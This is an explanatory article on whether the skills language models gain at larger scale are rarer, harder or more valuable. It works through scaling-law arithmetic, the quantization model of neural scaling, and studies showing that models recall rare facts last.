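# Whether the skills language models learn at larger scale are rarer, harder or more valuable

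## What does a model gain when its prediction error falls?

A large language model is a neural network that learns, in the first stage of its training, to predict the next word in a text from the words before it. Much of the progress in these models has come from making them larger and training them on more text. As developers do this, the prediction error falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. The curve flattens as it falls, so each tenfold increase in training computation lowers the error by less than the one before.

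Researchers disagree about what the later, smaller gains consist of. According to the quantization model, networks learn skills and facts in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text, so a larger model adds those needed too rarely for a smaller model to learn. According to another account, only the deepest reasoning can remove the last part of the error. Neither account shows whether the skills learned later are more valuable, though people often argue as if it did.

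### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which made scaling laws well known, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its web text averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Repeating this over a very large body of text is called pretraining.

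Surprise measures a model's prediction error. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, its surprise is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The loss is the average surprise over text the model has not seen, so lower is better. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits. *How scaling changes model behavior*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, explains bits as the number of yes-no questions an equivalent model would need to arrive at the right word.

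Take the sentence "Lima is in Peru", count each word as one token, and suppose that a small model, two larger models and the best possible predictor give the four words these (invented) probabilities:

| Word | Small model | Larger model A | Larger model B | Best possible predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 1/1024 (10 bits) | 1/1024 (10 bits) | 1/1024 (10 bits) | 1/1024 (10 bits) |
| is | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
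| in | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| Peru | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| Loss (average) | 5 bits | 4.5 bits | 4.5 bits | 4 bits |

No predictor can do well on the first word, because nothing comes before it. Even the best predictor gives "Peru" a probability of only one in four, because the writer might have written "South America" or "trouble" instead. The best predictor's remaining loss of 4 bits is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. Any loss above this is a model's reducible loss, which here is 1 bit for the small model and half a bit for each of the larger ones.

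### The scaling law

In words, the law is that the loss equals a fixed floor plus two penalties, one for the model's limited size and one for the limited text it has seen. Each penalty is a power law: multiply the size (or the amount of text) by some factor, and the penalty shrinks by a factor that is the same wherever one starts. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote it as

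L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which they describe as the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^a is there because even a perfectly trained network with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor, and B/D^b because training stops after a finite number of steps on a finite sample. They estimated the five constants from the final losses of over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. The formula is still the usual one, although *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason why the loss follows a power law at all as unclear. Accounts of which skills come late are, in part, attempts to supply that reason.

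The best-known estimate of how much a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss predates this formula. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, with no floor term, as a single power law in training compute with an exponent of 0.050. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. A loss of 3 nats falls to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12, so each tenfold increase removes fewer nats than the one before.

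Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that this trend had to level off eventually, because natural language has an entropy above zero. They also found that their own equations conflicted at around 10^24 arithmetic operations, give or take an order of magnitude, where the law for compute predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 10^23 operations, which is close to that point.

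With a floor in the formula, the arithmetic looks different. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research institute Epoch AI, reconstructed much of the Chinchilla data from a published chart and found that the original fit was wrong, chiefly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected floor is 1.82 nats, with exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. When the two exponents are nearly equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute, so the two should grow in step. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and if a developer splits it in the best way, both penalties shrink as compute to the power −ab/(a+b), which comes to −0.178. A tenfold increase then leaves 66% of the reducible loss and removes the other third. Starting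 from Chinchilla, the corrected constants give:

| Training compute | Reducible loss (nats) | Total loss (nats) | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 10 times | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 100 times | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 times | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 |

The first tenfold increase therefore removes a third of the avoidable error but lowers the loss by less than 3%. A loss of 1.974 nats is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens at every step, and the floor of 1.82 nats to guessing among about six.

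The floor, E, is uncertain, though. Researchers extrapolate it from the fitted curve as the loss at infinite model size and infinite data, and it depends on the text and on how the software splits that text into tokens. The original fit put E at 1.69 nats, and the corrected fit, which used largely the same training runs, put it at 1.82. Chinchilla had about 0.23 nats left to remove under the original constants and about 0.16 under the corrected ones. Claims about "the last part of the error" therefore concern a small difference between a measured loss and an extrapolated floor.

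### One average, many skills

Models A and B in the Lima example have the same loss, 4.5 bits, but model A has learned something about English word order and model B has learned a fact about geography. Nobody could tell from the loss alone which model had learned which.

The same ambiguity holds at full scale, where the loss is averaged over an enormous number of tokens. A fall of 0.053 nats could mean that the model became very slightly better at everything. It could equally mean that the probability it gave the correct token rose from 1% to nearly 100% on about one token in ninety, and that nothing else changed. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which technologies produced it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Gwern Branwen likewise pointed out that the curves showed how much further the loss could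 fall, but not what real-world capabilities each further reduction would bring.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence of how much information the average loss leaves out. It forecasts models' scores on 66 tasks. Scores on some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off and a few get worse, even while the loss falls smoothly. The usual method fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to score. Its forecasts were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, even though it was given the true future loss, which no real forecaster has. A small neural network that used each task's earlier scores and the losses on individual tokens was off by 1.99 points.

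Roughly nine tenths of that improvement came from using the task's own earlier scores with a more flexible method, and only about a tenth came from the token-by-token losses. But adding the individual losses to the earlier scores did help, while adding the average loss did not, as one would expect if averaging discards information about skills. The tasks all had a fixed set of answers, and the largest model had 12 billion parameters, so the proportions may well differ for writing, programming or much larger systems.

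Small changes in loss can also have large effects. Interconnects compares this to chip manufacturing, where hundreds or thousands of steps must all succeed. If a task takes 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time, so a tiny gain in reliability looks like a new ability. But this calculation assumes that errors are independent and can't be corrected. If a model keeps failing at the same step because it lacks a particular skill, better general reliability won't help the next model unless it has also learned that skill.

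### Rare, hard and valuable

A skill can be rare, hard or valuable without having the other two properties, but discussions of what larger models learn tend to treat the three words as near-synonyms.

A skill's use frequency is the share of tokens in the training text on which having the skill would improve the prediction, and a skill is rare if that share is small. Knowing who played in goal for a particular third-division football club in 1957 is rare. It is not hard, because it takes only a single act of recall, and almost nobody would pay for it.

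A skill is hard if it takes many steps or combines many layers of simpler skills (its compositional depth). Adding a long list of numbers is hard in this sense, because getting the total right means adding each column of digits in turn and carrying correctly every time. The skill is not especially rare, since totals appear all over the web in price lists, accounts and league tables. Hardly anyone would pay a language model to do it, because a spreadsheet already does it for almost nothing.

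A skill is valuable if people would pay for its use. Correct spelling and grammar are valuable because companies pay proofreaders and buy software subscriptions to get them. Yet nearly every sentence of edited text requires them, and most of the correct choices depend on a few neighbouring words.

These examples are deliberately clear-cut, but many skills are mixed. Diagnosing an unusual disease from confusing symptoms is plausibly rare, hard and valuable, which may be why the three properties are easily confused. They are also measured differently. One could in principle count how often a skill is used in a body of text. Depth depends on which simpler skills one takes as the starting point. Value depends on the buyer and the date. For example, offices once employed people to add columns of numbers, which computers now do.

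Of a skill's rarity, difficulty and value, only rarity directly affects how much the skill lowers the loss. The average loss falls by the fraction of tokens on which the skill helps, multiplied by the average reduction in loss on those tokens. A skill that helps on one token in a million and saves 5 nats each time lowers the loss by 0.000005 nats, whether it supplies a goalkeeper's name or a diagnosis that saves a patient's life, because the loss doesn't measure value. Difficulty matters indirectly, since it may affect how much compute a model needs to learn the skill.

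Forecasting the next model by counting orders of magnitude of compute, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, requires going from compute to loss, from loss to skills, and from skills to usefulness. Even the first step is less reliable than the smooth curves suggest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts less accurately as the gap in compute widens between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, or about two and a half orders of magnitude beyond it, the versions' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed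 by a factor of between 14 and 146, or one to two orders of magnitude.

Even if a forecast of the loss is correct, what the next model can do depends on what the gain consists of. If it is mostly rare facts and skills, the next model will know more about many obscure subjects but do most everyday tasks about as well as the last one, and a smaller model trained on well-chosen text might match it on the tasks customers care about. If the gain is harder reasoning, the next model could solve whole classes of problems that the last one could not, and choosing better text might not be an easy substitute for scale. Interconnects predicts that the loss will keep falling for a couple more orders of magnitude, and objects mainly to the qualitative claims about the technology's impact that accompany the plots in *Situational Awareness*.

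## How can rarity alone explain the scaling curve?

Loss can fall smoothly even if a network learns each skill suddenly, as long as there are a great many skills and some help on far more tokens than others. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a mathematical model. In its simplest version, every skill is equally hard to learn, and larger networks do better only because they also learn the rarer skills. These assumptions are enough for loss to follow one power law in the number of parameters and another in the amount of training text.

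### Skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues call the basic unit of learning a quantum, after Max Planck's discrete packets of energy. A quantum might retrieve a single fact or carry out an algorithm. To continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", for example, a network needs some procedure for addition, because memorising the answer to every possible sum would be very inefficient.

The model rests on three hypotheses. Predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not learned. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, so a larger network knows everything a smaller one knows and something more. And the quanta's use frequencies follow a power law. If k is a quantum's position in the list, counting from the most frequently used, it helps on a share of tokens

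p_k = k^−(α+1) / Z

where α is a positive number and Z is the constant that makes all the shares add up to 1. With α = 0.34, for instance, the 1,000th quantum is about 22 times rarer than the 100th. A larger α would mean that use frequencies fall more steeply down the list.

### From skills to loss

Suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that knowing the quantum always lowers the loss on that token by the same amount, s. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of E, the irreducible loss, on the tokens that depend on them, and E + s on all the others. Its overall loss is therefore

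L(n) = E + s × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that depend on a quantum the network lacks. For large n it is very nearly the area under the curve x^−(α+1)/Z from n to infinity, and that area is n^−α/(αZ). Writing K for s/(αZ), this gives

L(n) = E + K·n^−α

So the loss is a fixed floor plus a power law in the number of skills learned. The exponent is α rather than α+1 because the reducible loss comes from all the missing skills together. Skills further down the list are rarer, but there are so many of them that their combined loss falls more slowly than the frequency of the next skill to be learned.

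This also explains how smooth progress and sudden new abilities can coexist. A task improves abruptly at some scale if it depends on one quantum, or on several with similar use frequencies, and gradually if it draws on quanta with widely different frequencies. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when a capability will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text.

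### From parameters and text to skills

To turn this into the usual kind of scaling law, we need to know how many quanta a network of a given size can learn from a given amount of text. For network size, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta a network holds, n, is then proportional to its number of parameters, N, and the reducible loss shrinks as N^−α.

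"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network learns a quantum once the training text contains at least τ examples of its use. If τ were 1,000, a skill that helps on one token in a million would take a billion tokens to learn. D tokens contain about D × p_k examples of the k-th quantum, so the rarest quantum the network can learn is the n-th, where D × p_n = τ. Since p_n falls as n^−(α+1), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss shrinks as D^(−α/(α+1)).

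The exponent for text, α/(α+1), is always smaller than the exponent for parameters, α. Doubling the parameters doubles the number of skills a network can hold, but doubling the text mostly adds examples of skills the network already has, and only a small part of the new text covers the next most common ones. Michaud and colleagues also derive α/(α+1) for the number of training steps, by assuming that a skill half as common takes twice as many steps to learn.

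Marcus Hutter had found this exponent two years earlier, in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). In his model a learner masters an item after seeing it once, so τ is 1. Michaud and colleagues point out that this makes individual learning curves vary a great deal by chance, and that a higher threshold reduces this variation. Hutter tested the idea with a simple word classification task on the first 20,469 words of a book, and a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well. If the number of distinct items is finite, though, the error in his theory eventually falls faster than a power law, because the learner runs out of new items.

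The derivation doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) reports that research on people learning to debug, assemble and repair equipment had independently produced the same formula. It also describes a learner who faces K equally common situations. The unmastered share then falls exponentially with experience D, as e^(−D/K), instead of following a power law. In these models, the long, flattening tail of the curve therefore comes from some situations being rarer than others.

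### A worked example

This example uses α = 0.34, close to the exponent of 0.348 for parameters in the corrected Chinchilla fit. Michaud and colleagues don't work through such a case, so the figures that follow come from applying their formulas.

Suppose a developer increases parameters and text together so that the network runs out of room and out of examples at the same point in the list. Parameters then grow in proportion to n, the number of skills learned, and text in proportion to n^1.34. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so it grows as n^2.34. The number of skills therefore grows as compute to the power 1/2.34, or in general 1/(2+α).

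A tenfold increase in compute therefore gives 10^(1/2.34), or about 2.7 times as many skills. The last of them is 2.7^1.34, or about 3.7 times, rarer than the last one before, which is why the developer needs 3.7 times as much text. The reducible loss falls to 2.7^−0.34, or about 72%, of what it was. If the first network knows 1,000 skills (an invented number), three successive tenfold increases look like this:

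| Training compute | Skills learned | New skills | Rarest skill learned | Tokens that depend on a missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | | 1 token in 37,000 | 7.93% |
| 10 times | 2,675 | 1,675 | 1 token in 139,000 | 5.67% |
| 100 times | 7,157 | 4,482 | 1 token in 518,000 | 4.06% |
| 1,000 times | 19,145 | 11,988 | 1 token in 1.9 million | 2.91% |

The third increase adds about seven times as many skills as the first but lowers the loss only half as much. The loss curve can therefore flatten even while models learn more new skills with each increase than with the one before, though this doesn't show whether those skills are valuable.

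In this example, the quantization model predicts that a tenfold increase in compute leaves about 72% of the reducible loss, but the corrected Chinchilla fit gives about 66%. The difference comes mainly from the exponent for text, which should be 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, under the model, but which Besiroglu and colleagues estimated at 0.366. The model also implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by about 40% with each tenfold increase in compute, while the fit's nearly equal exponents imply that it hardly changes.

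In 2023, Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many earlier studies. The exponents originally published for Chinchilla were slightly closer to their prediction than to the rival prediction of equal exponents, but they considered the evidence as a whole too messy to settle the matter. The later correction moved the Chinchilla exponents away from their prediction, so the best-known scaling law for language models now counts against the simplest version of the theory. It doesn't necessarily count against the idea that rare skills are learned last, because the exponents would also change if, for example, some skills took more resources to learn than others.

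### An experiment with known skills

Nobody has a complete list of the skills used to predict English text, so Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task whose skills they had defined themselves.

Each input in the main experiment is a string of 600 zeros and ones. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a one, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must perform. The other 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions among those 100, and the right answer is whether those three positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The network has to learn the positions from examples. Each skill is close to all-or-nothing, because a network that has found only two of the three positions still has to guess the third bit, which changes the answer half the time.

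The researchers then made some subtasks much more common than others by drawing the k-th one with probability proportional to k^−1.4 (so α was 0.4). They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples, for 200,000 steps.

On every subtask the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped quickly, generally sooner on common subtasks than on rare ones. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly, close to a power law. The same pattern appeared when the researchers varied the size of the network or the dataset. Networks failed to learn a subtask below a rough threshold of size, and as the network or dataset grew, they learned more subtasks, approximately in order of frequency. The order was less regular for network size, possibly because a network's random starting values influence which subtasks it learns.

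The theory was right about the mechanism but less accurate about the exponents:

- With α at 0.4, the loss should have fallen with training steps at an exponent of about 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. Rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. A subtask 100 times rarer took about 42 times as many steps to learn, not 100 times.
- The exponent for parameters was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. Michaud and colleagues suspect that a network's size affects how easily it learns as well as how much it can hold.
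- The exponent for data was well above the prediction when α was small. The researchers had stopped each run when its average test loss was lowest, which cut off some subtasks before the network had learned them. When they counted subtasks learned after that point too, the number grew with the data roughly as predicted.

The faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of the discrepancy in training steps. Putting the measured learning times into the formula gives an exponent of about 0.35, well short of 0.45. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the list has only 500 entries. The derivation assumes an infinite list, and a network nearing the end of a finite one will improve faster than a power law, as in Hutter's analysis.

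The experiment shows that if the data have the right structure, many sudden gains, from the most frequent skills to the rarest, can produce smooth scaling. Testing whether ordinary text has that structure requires real language models.

### Where the frequencies come from

Michaud and colleagues assume that use frequencies follow a power law. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) tries to derive this power law from the shape of the data. The derivation uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly placed connections join points into clusters. When connections are sparse, the points form many separate clusters. Above a critical density of connections, one giant cluster contains a large share of the points.

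Brill models a dataset in this way, with related examples connected to one another. Below the critical density, the data fall into separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Brill treats each cluster as a subtask and equates these subtasks with Michaud and colleagues' quanta, so the more common a skill is, the larger its cluster.

Above the critical density, a single connected structure dominates the data, so there are no separate skills to learn one by one. A network improves by approximating that structure more finely. This also produces a power law, of a kind that Sharma and Kaplan had earlier derived from the number of dimensions along which the data vary. Brill tested the theory on toy datasets from percolation simulations, so the tests don't show whether natural text is above or below the critical density. If it is above, larger models become more precise everywhere, and rarity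 explains much less of the scaling curve.

A power law in the loss can also come from how small patterns combine into larger ones. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies artificial data generated by layers of rules. Each high-level feature expands into a group of lower-level ones, somewhat as a sentence expands into phrases and then words. In next-token prediction, the loss on such data follows a power law even when all the rules are equally common. Making some rules much rarer than others changes the local details of the curve but not its long-run rate of decline. But on classification tasks, unequal rule frequencies turn an S-shaped learning curve into a power law.

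Rarity is therefore enough to produce a power law, but a power law can also arise without it. The shape of the loss curve alone can't establish that the skills a model learned last are its rarest.

### One law for parameters and text together

The two exponents describe extreme cases, in which only parameters or only text is scarce. In practice both are limited, and the Chinchilla formula adds a separate penalty for each. Under the quantization model, the two limits would probably combine differently, because both restrict the number of skills a language model can learn.

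Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, set out such a law, drawing on a later essay by Michaud. The simplest assumption would be that a network learns as many skills as the scarcer of the two resources allows. They replace this abrupt limit with a smooth one, in which 1/n is a sum of one term for parameters and one for text. Since the reducible loss is proportional to n^−α, or (1/n)^α, the result is

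L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, since repeating text supplies no examples of skills that it doesn't contain. The formula reduces to the law for parameters when text is unlimited and to the law for text when parameters are unlimited. Xu and colleagues say that many other formulas would also do this, and that theirs is a convenient interpolation.

In the Chinchilla formula, the penalties for limited model size and limited text are added together, so extra text lowers the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. Under the rarity explanation, if size and text both limit the number of skills a model learns, extra text should help a large model more, because a small one has no room for the rare skills that the text would teach. Xu and colleagues found that the benefit of extra text did grow with model size when they trained models of five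 sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, repeated many times.

Across these 20 combinations, the Chinchilla formula had a typical error of 0.027 nats and the quanta law 0.013, although the quanta law has one fewer adjustable constant. When the researchers fitted the formulas without the 400-million-token runs and then predicted those runs, the errors were 0.031 and 0.015. A variant they call SoftQ had errors of only 0.008 in the first test and 0.006 in the second, but it has an extra constant, not supplied by the theory of quanta, for how sharply the limit shifts from parameters to text.

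These results favour a shared limit over two separate penalties, at least for small models that reread a small amount of text. They reveal little about the distribution of skills. For the quanta law, the best-fitting α was 0.135 and the estimated floor was 0.23 nats on Xu and colleagues' own runs. On another group's runs, α was 0.496 and the floor was 2.32 nats. Leaving out the largest text budget lowered the estimated floor to practically zero, which would mean that text is perfectly predictable. So a formula can predict losses well within this range even when the data barely constrain its constants.

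### The assumptions that matter most

Michaud and colleagues think their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. But the claim that skills learned later are rarer depends more on the simplifying assumptions that skills are independent, that each use of any skill reduces loss by the same amount, and that all skills take the same resources to learn.

A model can learn independent skills in any order, so how often each skill is used can determine which it learns first. But a skill that requires another can only be learned after it, however often it is used. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that the quanta might be better described as a network of dependencies than as a simple list.

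The assumption that every quantum gives the same benefit per use can be partly relaxed. The researchers also worked out a version in which a network that lacks a quantum falls back on the token's overall frequency, so that missing a rare quantum raises the loss more each time. The loss still came out close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction. A stronger link between rarity and benefit would be harder to detect. If the benefit per use rose as k^0.2, for example, use frequencies that fell as k^−1.54 would give exactly the same exponent as equal benefits and frequencies that fell as k^−1.34. The loss curve depends on frequency multiplied by benefit, so one can't recover the two separately from it.

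The model leaves out difficulty by assuming that every skill takes the same number of parameters. Suppose instead that one skill comes up ten times as often as another but takes a hundred times as many parameters. A network could use the space needed for the common skill to store a hundred of the rarer kind, which would reduce its loss ten times as much. It would therefore do best to learn the common skill late, because that skill is harder. The sparse parity experiment could not have revealed this effect, because all 500 subtasks involved exactly three bits.

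## Do real language models learn rare things last?

Language models do mostly learn rare facts last. They recall well-known facts before obscure ones, and larger models recall more of the obscure ones. The evidence is much thinner for procedures, such as adding numbers or continuing a list. Researchers have found groups of predictions that seem to rely on the same skill, but they haven't shown that models learn the most frequently used skills first. This is partly because uses of a procedure are hard to count. Someone with access to the training text can count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, but it is much harder to count the tokens that knowing how to carry a digit would help a model predict.

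### Loss on single tokens

After their artificial parity task, Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. They ran seven of the models on about 10 million tokens of test text and recorded the loss on every token. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Across the six smallest models, the average loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. They left the largest model out of that estimate because it didn't fit the curve.

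The loss on single tokens changed much less regularly than the average loss. On some tokens it dropped at one particular model size, but more typically it fell at several. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and polygenic if several quanta each improve it a little.

With these two labels, the theory can fit almost any curve, because a sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline as many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that using these labels assumes the theory is true. The gradual declines could equally mean that the models learn nothing in discrete units.

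Pythia's losses also don't divide into two groups as they do in the parity task, where a network has either solved a subtask or is close to guessing. The most common loss is close to zero, and larger models reach it on more tokens, but tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits account for most of the average. This objection isn't decisive, because natural text contains many tokens that no model could predict, like "Lima" at the start of a sentence, and these would blur any division between learned and unlearned skills.

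### Are the sudden drops real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many sudden improvements on whole tasks come from the scoring rule. If an answer earns a point only when every token is right, steady gains on single tokens compound into an apparent jump. A rule that gave credit for each correct token would show steady progress.

This argument weakens any case for discrete skills that rests on benchmark scores. It doesn't apply directly to the Pythia curves, because the loss on a single token gives partial credit. A model that raises the right token's probability from 1% to 2% lowers its loss by one bit. But Michaud and colleagues pointed out that the sharp drops could be illusory for another reason. They had only one training run for each model size, so an apparent drop might be due to chance.

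Michaud later checked this with models trained from other random seeds (numbers that determine a network's starting values, among other things). Many of the sharp drops became partial progress. That removes some of the best evidence for discreteness in language models, though it doesn't rule discreteness out. If chance affects the size at which a network picks up a skill, as it may have in the parity experiment, averaging several runs will turn a jump into a slope. To tell the difference, one would have to look at the runs separately. Each run should either have the skill or lack it if skills are discrete, but most should be somewhere in between if learning is gradual.

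Whether late skills are rare is a separate question. A model could improve smoothly at everything and still improve at common things first.

### Grouping predictions by skill

To find out what the quanta of a language model might be, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by the part of the network that seemed to predict them. For each token, they calculated the gradient, a list of how much the loss on that token would change with a slight adjustment to each parameter. If a network uses the same part to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers then used a standard clustering program to group the tokens by the angles between their gradients.

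The calculation takes a lot of compute, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model and to 10,000 tokens on which its loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning that it gave the right token a probability of more than 90%. When they divided the tokens into 400 clusters, many of the clusters, but not all, made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numerical sequence, and the tokens it had to predict were different numbers. Most clusters contained a single repeated token, but the model was usually predicting it for the same reason each time.

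The sizes of the clusters provide a rough test of the theory. Pythia's loss has an exponent of 0.083, so the size of the k-th largest cluster should be proportional to k^−1.083. Nobody knows the right number of clusters, so Michaud and colleagues tried many, plotted cluster size against rank for each, and estimated the exponent from the slope along the outer edge of the curves. Between the 100th and the 1,000th cluster, it was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and concluded that the result was very roughly compatible with the theory.

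The margin is so wide that the test was unlikely to fail. The exponent of 0.083 comes from treating the whole loss as a power law. The corrected Chinchilla fit, which first subtracts a floor from the loss, has an exponent of 0.348 for parameters. That would imply cluster sizes falling as k^−1.35, which is also within 0.2 of the measurement. The method also assigns each token to one skill, although the loss curves suggest that most tokens depend on several.

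More importantly, the clustering doesn't test the order in which models learn skills. A very small model already predicts all the clustered tokens almost perfectly, so the clusters contain skills that models learn early. Showing that models learn rare skills late would require finding the same skills in models of different sizes and comparing when each appears.

### Facts and the documents that contain them

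Facts are easier to study, because researchers can estimate their frequency without looking inside the model. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran software over 2.1 terabytes of training text to identify the people, places and other entities in each document. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. When they checked 300 such documents by hand, about 60% contained at least some relevant information.

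The more relevant documents there were, the more often models answered correctly. BLOOM, an openly released model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of trivia questions right when there were around ten relevant documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

The evidence suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, as were language models given the right Wikipedia paragraph. So the models could answer the rare questions when given the information, but they had not stored the facts.

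Kandpal and colleagues also tested cause and effect. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The experiment shows that models learn these facts from the documents the researchers counted. It doesn't show how many documents a model needs, because they deleted all of them for each question.

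The paper also estimates how large a model would have to be to know rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in almost a straight line against the logarithm of its size. Extending that line to human accuracy gave a model with over 10^18 parameters, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. The paper's introduction instead gives 10^15 as an example. The trend covers only two and a half orders of magnitude in model size, and both figures extend it by several more, so neither is a reliable estimate. Still, the result suggests that scaling up BLOOM would have been a very inefficient way to teach it rare facts.

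The largest BLOOM model did better than the smallest on common facts as well as rare ones, so rarity didn't explain all of the improvement. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

### What newer models know

Later studies support the main finding. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared models of different sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on infrequent ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed recall through six stages of training. The model learned many frequent facts early, and the link between a fact's frequency and correct recall strengthened as training went on.

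In the broadest recent test, *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated system checked whether each work existed and whether its details were right, and a separate model judged whether it was relevant. Across 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, size accounted for 42% of the variation in the quality of the references, and the number of published works on the topic for another 18%.

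Larger models also recalled more obscure works. Among correct references from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the median work had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

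Even very large models still have trouble with rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Their published coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion, so the estimate is rough, but both figures are far beyond the largest model they tested. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) also report that failures on infrequent knowledge persist despite scaling.

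The references also suggest that a model can partly know a fact. Models often named a real work but got its year, journal or one of its authors wrong. Smith and colleagues explain recall in terms of signal and noise. A fact that appears more often in the training text leaves a stronger signal, and a larger network has less interference between the facts it stores. Models would then learn rare facts last, as in the quantization model, but would learn each one gradually. The study can't confirm this mechanism because the researchers didn't have the models' training text, so they used the number of published works as a stand-in for frequency, and they couldn't vary frequency and model size independently.

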